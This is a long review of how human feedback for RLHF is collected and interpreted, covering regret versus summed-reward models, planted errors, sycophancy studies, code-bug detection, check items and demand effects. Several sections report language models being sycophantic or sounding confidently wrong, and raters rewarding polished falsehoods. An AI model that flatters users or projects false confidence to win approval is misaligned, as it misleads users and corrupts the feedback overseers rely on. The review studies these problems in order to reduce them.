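Showing the numbers had a large effect on both kinds of choice, but it works only if the software already knows the reward, and then there is no need to ask anyone. Training is more practical, but the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" Answering that is closer to doing arithmetic than to stating a preference, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

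People trained in regret did not carry that training over to the spaceship game. They found it harder to stay focused than those trained in summed reward, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game wore them out. The control group already followed regret 73 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

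The new wording significantly increased agreement with summed reward (p = 0.016) but not with regret (p = 0.71). The first result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the test treated each group's more than 400 choices as independent, although they came from only nine people. If seven of the nine had answered like the control group and the other two had followed summed reward every time, agreement with summed reward would have been about 65 percent, almost exactly what the researchers found. The researchers had also removed 33 of the 60 people recruited for this experiment for failing attention and comprehension checks.

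Another version of the game had tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Here the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to count good and bad luck as well as good decisions. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it made people's choices significantly more likely under the regret model, which ignores luck. The researchers had picked their questions by voting among themselves, and this result suggests that designers should test a question before relying on what they think it means.

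The control groups also help to check the earlier study. In the first experiment, everyone, including the control group, saw the opportunity cost displayed while learning the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they taught the game as the earlier study had. If that included the display, the earlier participants had already learned to think about regret before making any choices. But the control groups in the later van experiments saw only the score so far while learning, and answered a neutral question. Regret still matched 69 or 70 percent of their choices, compared with 54 or 55 percent for summed reward, so the display is unlikely to explain all of regret's success.

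### A flaw in calibration or a way to fix the meaning

If a company calibrates its software by asking people which path has better immediate outcomes, and then asks its customers which path they prefer, the software will interpret the customers' choices with the wrong feedback model. A calibration result describes how people answer a particular question after particular instructions, and the company can't assume it describes people in general.

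The company could avoid the problem by asking the same question both times. It could also choose a question whose answers are easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor this approach and compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. They also suggest deliberately asking more than one question. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

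I would expect this to work best when the instructions ask for something people are already inclined to do.

People taught the regret rule rated their agreement with it 6.3 out of 7 on average, while people taught the summed-reward rule rated theirs 4.2. A person who applies a rule they only half agree with reports the result of a calculation, and the software may learn little about what they want. Instructions can also backfire, as they did when Cederborg and colleagues told people how Pac-Man would interpret silence.

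Closer agreement with a model does not guarantee a better reward function either. The people trained in summed reward followed that model much more closely than the control group did, yet the software recovered poor reward functions from their choices. In most of their pairs, the two paths were equally long, so the choices again left the penalty for a move ambiguous. Adding 50 artificial comparisons between paths of different lengths improved the results considerably.

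Designers of RLHF systems can't avoid this decision, because they have to word their instructions somehow. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that existing systems handle such decisions in very different ways, often without a stated reason.

### What people expect the agent to manage

The regret model assumes that people imagine perfect behavior after the recording ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question this assumption with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one.

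Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points if the car arrives and −30 if it falls, while the safe road is worth 6. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is better. For a car that falls one time in five, the cliff road is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. The safe road is better once the chance of falling exceeds 10 percent.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the person believes the agent will follow after training. In their experiment, priming participants with different ideas of the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results than a more accurate belief did. Training people to judge paths by the "biggest possible final score" could therefore teach them to prefer the path along the cliff even for a mediocre driver.

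Other researchers have proposed similar compromises. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the reward they expect in the future to the reward they have seen. The paper shows that software can still infer people's goals under this model, however wrong their expectations are. *SP3O* (2026) accepts the criticism of summed reward but assumes less than the regret model does. It requires people to understand only what tends to happen under the policy they are judging, which they can learn by watching it.

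*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the more cautious approach of simulating human choices between complete attempts at a task instead of short segments, because summed reward is easier to defend as the basis for a choice when little of the attempt is left out. But a choice between two long attempts gives less information about which moves were good.

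### Preferences people already hold

The van's rewards were new to the participants, who learned them in one sitting and received a fixed payment whatever they chose, so they had little reason to want anything else from the van. But people judging a household robot bring their own standards, and no quiz can check whether they have understood those standards correctly.

A small robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), suggests how such standards might enter people's choices. Five volunteers compared recorded movements, with the summed reward shown above each one to help in close cases. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the movement with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The explanation is also uncertain. An indirect movement may have high regret under the task's own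 reward, or people may simply prefer robots that move gracefully. The regret model could account for the first possibility but not the second.

People may not have settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but were worded differently, and the average ratings differed by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Two pairs can illustrate this effect but are too few to measure it well. The survey also varied the wording of the material people judged, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the question. But if a change of wording can move a rating that far, there may be no stable reward function for any feedback model to recover.

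The difference between summed reward and regret matters less when people judge a single complete answer from a language model, because there is no unfinished path to evaluate. It could matter more for systems that take many steps, where a person may see only part of the work.

Researchers could test the models on existing preferences by using a task people know well, such as choosing a route home. They could ask one group the neutral question and another the question about decision-making, learn a reward function from each person's answers under each model, and let that person choose between the complete routes that result. Nobody would have to teach participants the reward, but the researchers would lose their known labels. If someone rejected every route, the researchers could not easily tell whether the feedback model was wrong or the person had changed their mind.

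## Language-model answers with flaws put in on purpose

An experimenter who plants a mistake in a correct written answer knows which version is flawed. People don't have to be taught a reward first, as they did in the van game. The text is final before anyone reads it. Some people rate the correct version and others rate the flawed one, and the experimenter compares their ratings.

Experimenters can also vary how confident an answer sounds, how long it is, or whether it agrees with the user, while trying to keep everything else the same. This is harder in text than on a grid because a longer answer usually contains more information, and a more confident one may make more claims that could be false.

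### Why a false answer gets a high rating

Someone who gives a false answer a high rating may have missed the error. They may have noticed it but cared more about something else, such as the answer's clarity. Or they may have answered a different question from the one the experimenter meant, such as how pleasant the answer was to read instead of whether they would rely on it.

An overall rating doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose people rate an answer 6 out of 7 on average when it is correct and 5.4 when it contains a planted error. The experimenter then asks them to point out any errors, and asks a new group to rate the flawed answer using a clearer question.

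| Why the rating is high | Share who find the error | Rating from those who find it | Rating from those who don't | Average | Average with a clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They missed the error | 20% | 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| They cared more about something else | 80% | 5.25 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| They answered a different question | 80% | 5.25 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of people who find the error identifies the top row. Only the new question separates the other two rows, and it does so imperfectly, because people may also infer from a clearer question what they ought to care about.

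The order of the questions matters too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected overall scores from people who had just checked the answers for specific errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. An experimenter who wants ordinary ratings should therefore ask for them before mentioning errors.

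### Flawed reasoning about moral questions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured error detection and approval in the same people. They took 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short description, from a benchmark that labels the behavior in each as acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, they prepared two versions of a language model's step-by-step reasoning, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict.

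The researchers left some of the reasoning clean and put one error in the rest. To create the error, they removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely".

Each of 800 online workers saw one item. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

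| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors in reasoning with no planted error, so some of those who reported one in flawed reasoning had probably not noticed the planted error. If 15.5 percent would have said "yes" whether or not there was an error, about 28 percent noticed the missing step, compared with 60 to 63 percent for the other errors.

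Park and colleagues acknowledge that people may have noticed a missing step but not counted it as an error because they thought it was too obvious to need stating. A test on a language model suggests how much the definition of an error can matter. The model caught 31 percent of the missing steps when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79 percent, with no more false alarms, when the researchers defined the three kinds of error. Giving half of the human participants the same definitions would show how many had overlooked the gap and how many had excused it.

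The verdict also affected how often people reported errors.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict raised the figure by 17 to 27 percentage points, whether or not the reasoning contained a planted error. It seems to have made people more likely to report an error rather than better at finding one. Some may have been judging the verdict instead of the reasoning. That is understandable, since someone who rejects a conclusion has reason to think the argument for it contains a mistake.

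The study's main evidence that missed errors keep approval high comes from comparing people who saw flawed reasoning. Those who reported an error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who reported none gave 4.08 and 3.12, almost the same as people who saw clean reasoning. But a wrong verdict both lowers agreement and prompts reports of errors, so people who reported errors would agree less even if noticing an error changed nobody's mind.

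The published averages allow a rough correction. If the groups were of equal size, the verdict alone would produce agreement ratings of about 3.39 and 3.96, a difference nearly three-quarters as large as the observed gap, but it would produce only about a third of the gap in trust. So people who noticed an error do seem to have trusted the system less, which counts against the idea that they didn't care. They hardly changed their view of the verdict, but they didn't need to, because a verdict can be right even if the argument for it is bad.

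The paper's figures are less reliable for how often people missed an error and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust. For missing steps, it gives 27.5 percent overall but 42 and 35 percent for the two kinds of verdict, which cannot average to 27.5.

Confident wording reduced reports of errors to 40.5 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for hedged wording, but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. These percentages appear to include reasoning without planted flaws, because the flawed items alone average about 58 percent. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors, but it probably did hide some, because the effect was largest for missing steps.

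### Answers that sound sure of themselves

Hosking and colleagues had earlier studied confidence by giving language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or authoritatively. The models answered how-to questions, wrote product descriptions and summarized news articles. One group of online workers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

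| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by the researchers | Factual errors found by the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 12.5% of answers | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Be authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the workers reported errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often. The percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the difference in true error rates is uncertain, but the difference between the workers' and the researchers' findings is much clearer.

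Individual workers probably did better than the table suggests. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four judgments of each answer by majority, averaging ties, and they describe this experiment's setup as similar. If each worker independently noticed 30 percent of errors, the combined judgments would include only 22 percent.

The instructions also changed more than tone. Models told to be cautious refused to answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent without an instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Park and colleagues changed individual words instead, and their versions differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words), so the smaller effect they found is better evidence about confidence itself.

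Even a careful edit can add a flaw besides the intended one. When Park and colleagues ran an automatic check on their planted contradictions, a measure of missing steps got worse by 1.24 standard deviations and a measure of consistency by 1.04. Reversing a step also removes the support it gave to the conclusion, so a reader who objects to a contradiction may be objecting to the missing support.

Factual errors lowered the overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment much less than refusals did. The people who gave these scores may have missed most of the errors, or they may have noticed them and cared little. We can't tell which, because they did not say whether they had noticed any. Their instructions also asked how happy they would be with each response, while the people marking errors were told to look facts up.

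Telling people about an error afterwards can show whether they missed it or tolerated it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers about gardening, math and medicine at 3.77 on average, and of incorrect ones at 3.62. When the experimenters revealed which answers were correct, trust rose by 0.45 after correct answers and fell by 1.42 after incorrect ones. If most people had already noticed the errors and decided they didn't matter, learning about them should have made little difference to their trust.

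*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gave people search results so they could check a model's answers. They found more false claims and rated the model lower. This also suggests that people had missed errors they would have minded, but the extra reading may have lowered the ratings too.

### A long falsehood against a short truth

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared the effects of truth, length and language errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the answers where it had not followed instructions. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. In one answer with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress was to drink ten cups of coffee a day and practice "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

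The researchers collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 online workers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of them. The researchers summarized the choices with Elo ratings, which come from chess and use a logistic curve, as the preference models in the van study also do. The difference between two Elo ratings gives the expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

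| Comparison | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

For the workers, doubling the length of a correct answer helped more than removing several major errors from a long one. The experts judged so few pairs that their figures are rougher, but they clearly gave more weight to truth.

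Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, to check whether the workers had noticed the errors but valued detail more. On accuracy, the workers gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955, which amounts to a 51 percent chance of preferring the correct one. A preference for detail can't explain this, because the question was about accuracy and the answers were equally long. The workers may have missed the errors, paid little attention, or treated the accuracy question as another request for an overall opinion. Someone who had read about Floga would probably have noticed something odd, so it seems likely that some workers weren't paying attention, even though the researchers made everyone wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer.

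Length is especially hard to isolate. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was also the longer one 99.3 percent of the time, so those comparisons could barely distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length. The researchers produced longer versions of the weaker outputs and had 12 of the original annotators judge 300 pairs again. But they acknowledge that a longer version may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting can change quality in other ways.

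*When More Words Say Less* (2026) separates the length of image descriptions from how much information they contain. Its instructions warn participants that a long description may contain less information than a short one. The warning helps keep participants from judging information by length, but their choices may differ from those of people who weren't warned.

### Answers that agree with the user

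Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Online workers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. Five workers judged each pair and could not consult the internet.

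The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that a language model was also worse at identifying as false. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they were not the users who held the misconceptions. They could not look anything up, so a likely explanation, at least for the harder topics, is that they missed the errors.

The false answers also had an advantage in presentation. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and used a model of human preferences to choose the best, but they don't describe doing this for the corrections. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a polished falsehood, and is weaker evidence about the effect of agreement alone.

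Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from an existing RLHF dataset and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed that dataset and two others, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People may therefore have preferred some of the agreeing answers because they were correct.

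More recent experiments have put participants in the user's position. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests why. In one of its studies, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

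These participants chose whom they wanted to talk to, as they were asked to. A developer who treated their choices as judgments of how good the advice was would be using the wrong feedback model. Measuring the results of the advice separately would help. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this by giving people feedback on their writing from systems that vary in how sycophantic they are, then examining how people revise their drafts and how good the final text is.

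### Bugs hidden in code

Reviewers can miss errors even when they take their time. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did.

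McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. More time or better tools might help with some of these causes, but a clearer question would not give reviewers knowledge they lack.

The study also measured detection more precisely than a yes-or-no question can, by having raters who had a description of the planted bug judge whether each review mentioned it. A reviewer who complained about something else therefore got no credit for finding the bug. The raters scored each review's overall helpfulness separately.

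The contractors who planted the bugs had to check that a language model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes would be caught. The researchers also tested bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, but a person had already caught these, so they were easier to find. Neither set represents the natural errors that nobody has noticed. There are evidently many of those, since the trained critic found hundreds in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

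### Check items with known answers

Companies that pay people to rate answers often mix in check items, for which they already know the right response. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes checks that used obviously bad answers, including answers to a different prompt, sentences with their words in reverse order, and text with up to a third of its characters missing. Annotators who repeatedly failed the checks were removed from the project, and other people redid their work. Accuracy on the checks in the final dataset was over 97 percent.

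Such items are good for catching people who guess. Someone who pays attention half the time and otherwise picks at random gets 75 percent of two-choice checks right. They have a 24 percent chance of passing five in a row, but only a 0.3 percent chance of passing twenty.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check among 90 annotators. One kind gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The other kind, called golden questions, looked like the ordinary items but had a clear answer. Annotators who got every golden question right did better on the remaining items than those who got at least one wrong, and this gap was larger than the corresponding gap for the explicit instructions.

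In one of their models of an annotator's choices, Liu and colleagues use the logistic formula from the van game but multiply the difference in quality between the two answers by the annotator's effort, a number from 0 to 1. If one answer is 4 points better, an annotator with an effort of 1 chooses it 98 percent of the time, and one with an effort of 0.5 chooses it 88 percent of the time. If it is only half a point better, the figures are 62 and 56 percent, so a close comparison reveals much less about effort. This is one reason to use check items with clear answers.

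The formula also assumes that all annotators judge by the same standard of quality and differ only in effort, but the checks don't test whether they do. An annotator who prefers whichever answer sounds more confident will reject a scrambled answer as reliably as anyone else. But if a false answer seems 2 points better to them than a hesitant true one, they will choose it 73 percent of the time with half effort and 88 percent with full effort, so working harder makes their labels worse by the company's standard.

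Hosking and colleagues found signs of this difference between easy and hard items. Their first experiment included answers to the wrong prompt as checks, and people rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97 percent of the time, but workers in the second experiment, which had a similar setup, missed most of the factual errors. People in the first experiment also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Noticing that something was wrong apparently affected how they judged other qualities of the answer.

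The way a company chooses its golden questions can make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues select the pairs where a model trained on human preferences predicts with the most confidence which answer people will prefer, and they suggest having experts review the selection. Without that review, if most earlier annotators believed confident falsehoods, a falsehood could become the "right" answer, and an annotator who checked the facts would fail.

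Repeating items doesn't solve this either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends showing annotators some items twice, at least 20 items apart, and estimates that repeating 5 percent of them would add about 5 percent to the cost. Repetition exposes people who answer at random but, as the paper points out, it can't detect people who each interpret the question in their own consistent way.

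A company could add harder checks by planting a subtle error in a fluent, confident answer. The company would know the right response, even though the annotator might find it hard to identify. It should be careful about withholding pay from people who fail, because they may have worked hard and missed the error, or noticed it and still thought the answer was the better one. Asking them afterwards to mark any false sentences would help show whether they had noticed the error.

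## Guessed purposes, disbelief and artificial tasks

Annotators have a reason to say they noticed a planted error when a researcher asks them afterwards, because missing it looks careless. People in experiments with scripted agents may also respond unnaturally because they guess what the experimenter hopes to find, stop believing that the agent is learning from them, or do not care what it does.

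### How helpful participants can be

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking acquaintances for a favor and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment and were told to do the same, typically asked "Where?" In informal trials with three or four people per group, participants added random numbers, 224 sums to a sheet, and tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They tended to keep going for several hours and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

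Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed, so they look for its hypothesis and act in ways that support it, mostly without being aware of it. The cues that guide them, called demand characteristics, include rumors about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the experimenter expects a change. A virtual dog that takes a bad route twice and then a better one gives a similar cue, even without "bad dog" labels in the instructions.

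Such cues can produce a result without any real treatment. In one of Orne's experiments, people spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, without any sensory deprivation. Some had a red panic button. The others had no button and believed they were the control group in a sensory deprivation study. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the button differed from the controls in the direction expected from sensory deprivation (one-tailed p = 0.001).

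Orne also suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because people who know exactly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

### Large effects in person, small ones online

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured interviewees' wish to please the interviewer in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In the first experiment, the interviewer showed 200 people the same video on two identical phones and mentioned that one phone used her new video player. 103 people preferred the video on the phone with her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

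In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse. The table shows how many people out of 50 preferred it.

| | Interviewer linked to neither video | Local interviewer linked to the worse video | Foreign interviewer linked to the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| University students | 1 | Not tested | 10 |

The foreign interviewer needed a translator, so the drivers faced two people, and the difference in status was also larger. Some drivers probably saw that the video was worse and were too polite to say so. A researcher who treated their answers as preferences would have chosen the wrong video player.

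Results from online surveys are very different. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. This made no detectable difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect.

Mummolo and Peterson think demand effects are least likely in automated studies, because participants never meet the experimenter and usually see only one version of the material. Dell and colleagues' participants saw both options and had to tell the interviewer in person which one they preferred. People who train a virtual dog online are more like participants in an automated study, while people who teach a robot with a researcher nearby are closer to Dell and colleagues' rickshaw drivers.

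*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses inattention as a less reassuring explanation for the survey results. People who barely read the instructions can't act on a hypothesis contained in them. But in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, which had 2,254 participants in total, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found that people who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected without changing their behavior. They had evidently taken in the information.

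Automating an experiment doesn't always prevent participants' beliefs about it from affecting the results. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), people who believed they were testing a keyboard based on research typed better and rated it more highly. They may have tried harder to please the researchers, or the belief may have given them confidence.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied such cues. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but the expected range for a new study runs from 0.46 standard deviations away from it to 0.89 toward it. Ratings of MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs had a standard deviation of about 23 points. On their slider, the average effect would therefore be about 5 points, and the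 range would be from 11 points in the wrong direction to 20 in the expected one. The ratings of the improving and steady dogs differed by 28 points, so a strong demand effect could account for much of that difference, though an average one could not.

### Pushing people in both directions

An experimenter can measure how readily participants comply with the experimenter's wishes by stating those wishes openly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) developed a method that asks some participants for higher responses and others for lower ones. If the hidden cues in the experiment are weaker than these open requests, the average response without any experimenter demand lies between the two groups' averages.

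To find the limits on the difference between two conditions, A and B, the experimenter combines the pushes in the least and most favorable ways:

lowest difference = A pushed down − B pushed up

highest difference = A pushed up − B pushed down

Suppose we repeat the dog experiment with both kinds of push. The table combines the rounded average ratings from the original experiment with invented responses to the pushes.

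| Instructions | Improving dog | Steady dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 10 | −18 | 28 |
| Weak push, down or up | 7 or 13 | −21 or −15 | 22 to 34 |
| Strong push, down or up | −2 or 22 | −30 or −6 | 4 to 52 |

A weak push might be "We expect people who see these instructions to give higher ratings than they normally would." A strong one might be "You will do us a favor if you give higher ratings than you normally would." In a 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues found that the gap between people pushed up and people pushed down was about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations with weak wording and 0.25 to 1 with strong wording. The invented gaps of 6 and 24 points are near the top of those ranges.

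Even the strong pushes would leave the improving dog with the higher rating. But with groups as small as the original ones, the difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so an experimenter could not distinguish a lower limit of 4 from zero. Strong pushes give safer limits, but the range between them may be too wide to be useful. The published version of the paper estimates bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest.

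The method assumes that asking people to respond higher doesn't lower the average response. About 5 percent of people in the 2017 version did the opposite of what the researchers asked, which is too few to cause much trouble. The method suits evaluative feedback better than implicit reactions such as facial expressions, because people can move a slider a little further than usual, but trying to smile more than usual produces a posed smile.

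In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could reverse a known result by pushing participants strongly. In their laboratory sample, 236 undergraduates bid for lottery tickets with a $10 prize. On average they bid $1.87 for a 10 percent chance of winning, which is worth $1, and $6.33 for a 90 percent chance, which is worth $9. The researchers tried to weaken this pattern by asking one group to bid lower and another to bid higher. The first group still bid $1.74 for the unlikely prize, and the second bid only $6.11 for the likely one.

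None of the expected differences in the study disappeared or reversed in the laboratory sample or in two online samples. In the larger online samples, though, pushing participants in opposite directions could create a difference where the researchers expected none. Demand therefore threatens small effects, and claims that two conditions are the same, more than it threatens large differences.

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well when doubts remain. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from surveys and economic games. It should apply fairly well to the virtual dogs, but Dell and colleagues' interviews are a better guide to what happens when a participant knows that the person in the room built the robot.

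### How to ask about suspicion

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. The participants thought the study was about how well people could teach, but the researchers had programmed the robot to make a mistake and wanted to see how people reacted. Before revealing this, a researcher asked each participant whether they had realized the study's true purpose. Nobody had, although one person with a background in psychology suspected a hidden motive.

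This is weak evidence that the cover story worked, because the question revealed that there was a hidden purpose, and participants may not have wanted to admit to something that could spoil their data. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance", in which neither side pursues the matter because the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data and the participant doesn't want to have wasted everyone's time.

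Orne recommended starting with a general question about what the experiment was for, encouraging people to guess if they say they don't know, and leaving specific questions until much later. The interviewer should not know how the participant behaved.

A different question from Hayes and colleagues worked better. They asked participants whether they could tell how well the robot understood them, and what it had done to give that impression. One person answered that the robot had not reacted to changes in their tone of voice. This person had noticed a limit to what the robot could hear, even though the question had not mentioned deception.

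Guessing the study's purpose is also different from disbelieving the agent. A participant may have no idea why the experimenters are filming them and still be sure that the robot ignores what they say. In a study of feedback, this disbelief usually matters more than guessing the purpose.

Some participants distrust psychologists in general. One of Orne's said, "Psychologists always lie!" So when the interviewer finally asks people directly whether the agent followed a script, they also need answers from people whose agent really learned. If 30 percent of people with a scripted robot say yes, but so do 20 percent of people with a robot that really learned, much of the suspicion is general distrust.

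Removing suspicious participants from the analysis can introduce a new bias. A robot that keeps failing is likely to arouse more suspicion than one that succeeds, so the experimenter would remove more people from the group that saw it fail, and perhaps the most observant ones. Reporting the results both with and without the suspicious participants is safer.

Orne's other solution was to describe the procedure to people who haven't taken part, show them the materials and ask what they think the experimenter expects. If they predict the actual result, demand characteristics could explain it, though this doesn't prove that they did.

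Readers often can't tell whether researchers made any such checks. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* examined the method sections of experiments in two psychology journals and found that they very often omitted details about suspicion checks, deception and whether an experimenter was present.

### When feedback changes nothing

The dancing robot also failed by accident when its sensor confused similar movements. As the sessions went on, some participants paid less attention. One took something out of a pocket and another picked up the instruction sheet while the robot was dancing. Three said they were frustrated. Averaging reactions over such a session would underestimate how clearly people respond while they are still interested.

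People who doubt that an agent is learning may also start testing it. Suppose someone normally presses "good" after 90 percent of correct moves and 10 percent of wrong ones, but presses at random in a fifth of their responses to see what happens. The rates become 82 and 18 percent. The feedback looks noisier, although the person still means the same thing by "good" when they aren't testing the agent.

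Disbelief is a bigger problem when it differs between the groups in an experiment. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, the improving dog seemed to respond after being scolded on two trips, while the steady dog ignored the scolding. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect annoyance at the steady dog's failure to respond. An experimenter could test this by telling everyone beforehand that the dogs had finished learning and would not respond to ratings.

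An agent's manner can affect teaching even when its performance doesn't change. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to demonstrate dances to a robot that appeared to copy them. The robot's dancing and scores were the same whatever people did. The groups differed only in what the robot said about its scores. Some people heard suitable emotional responses, some heard responses that were often unsuitable, and others heard apathetic ones.

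People in the first group repeated their demonstrations more often and performed them more accurately than people in the other two. Emotion evidently had to fit the score to have this effect. The study measured demonstrations, so it doesn't show that praise or scolding would change in the same way. But it shows that a script has to control the agent's voice and expressions as well as its moves. If a robot sounds cheerful after its planted errors in one condition and bored in another, the experimenter can't attribute a difference in teaching to the errors.

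### Hidden operators, human and artificial

A human operator struggles to be that consistent. Only 5.4 percent of the Wizard of Oz experiments in Riek's review reported training the operator beforehand, and 24.1 percent reported using the method iteratively, which would let researchers fix problems between rounds. Riek proposed guidelines for reporting such details.

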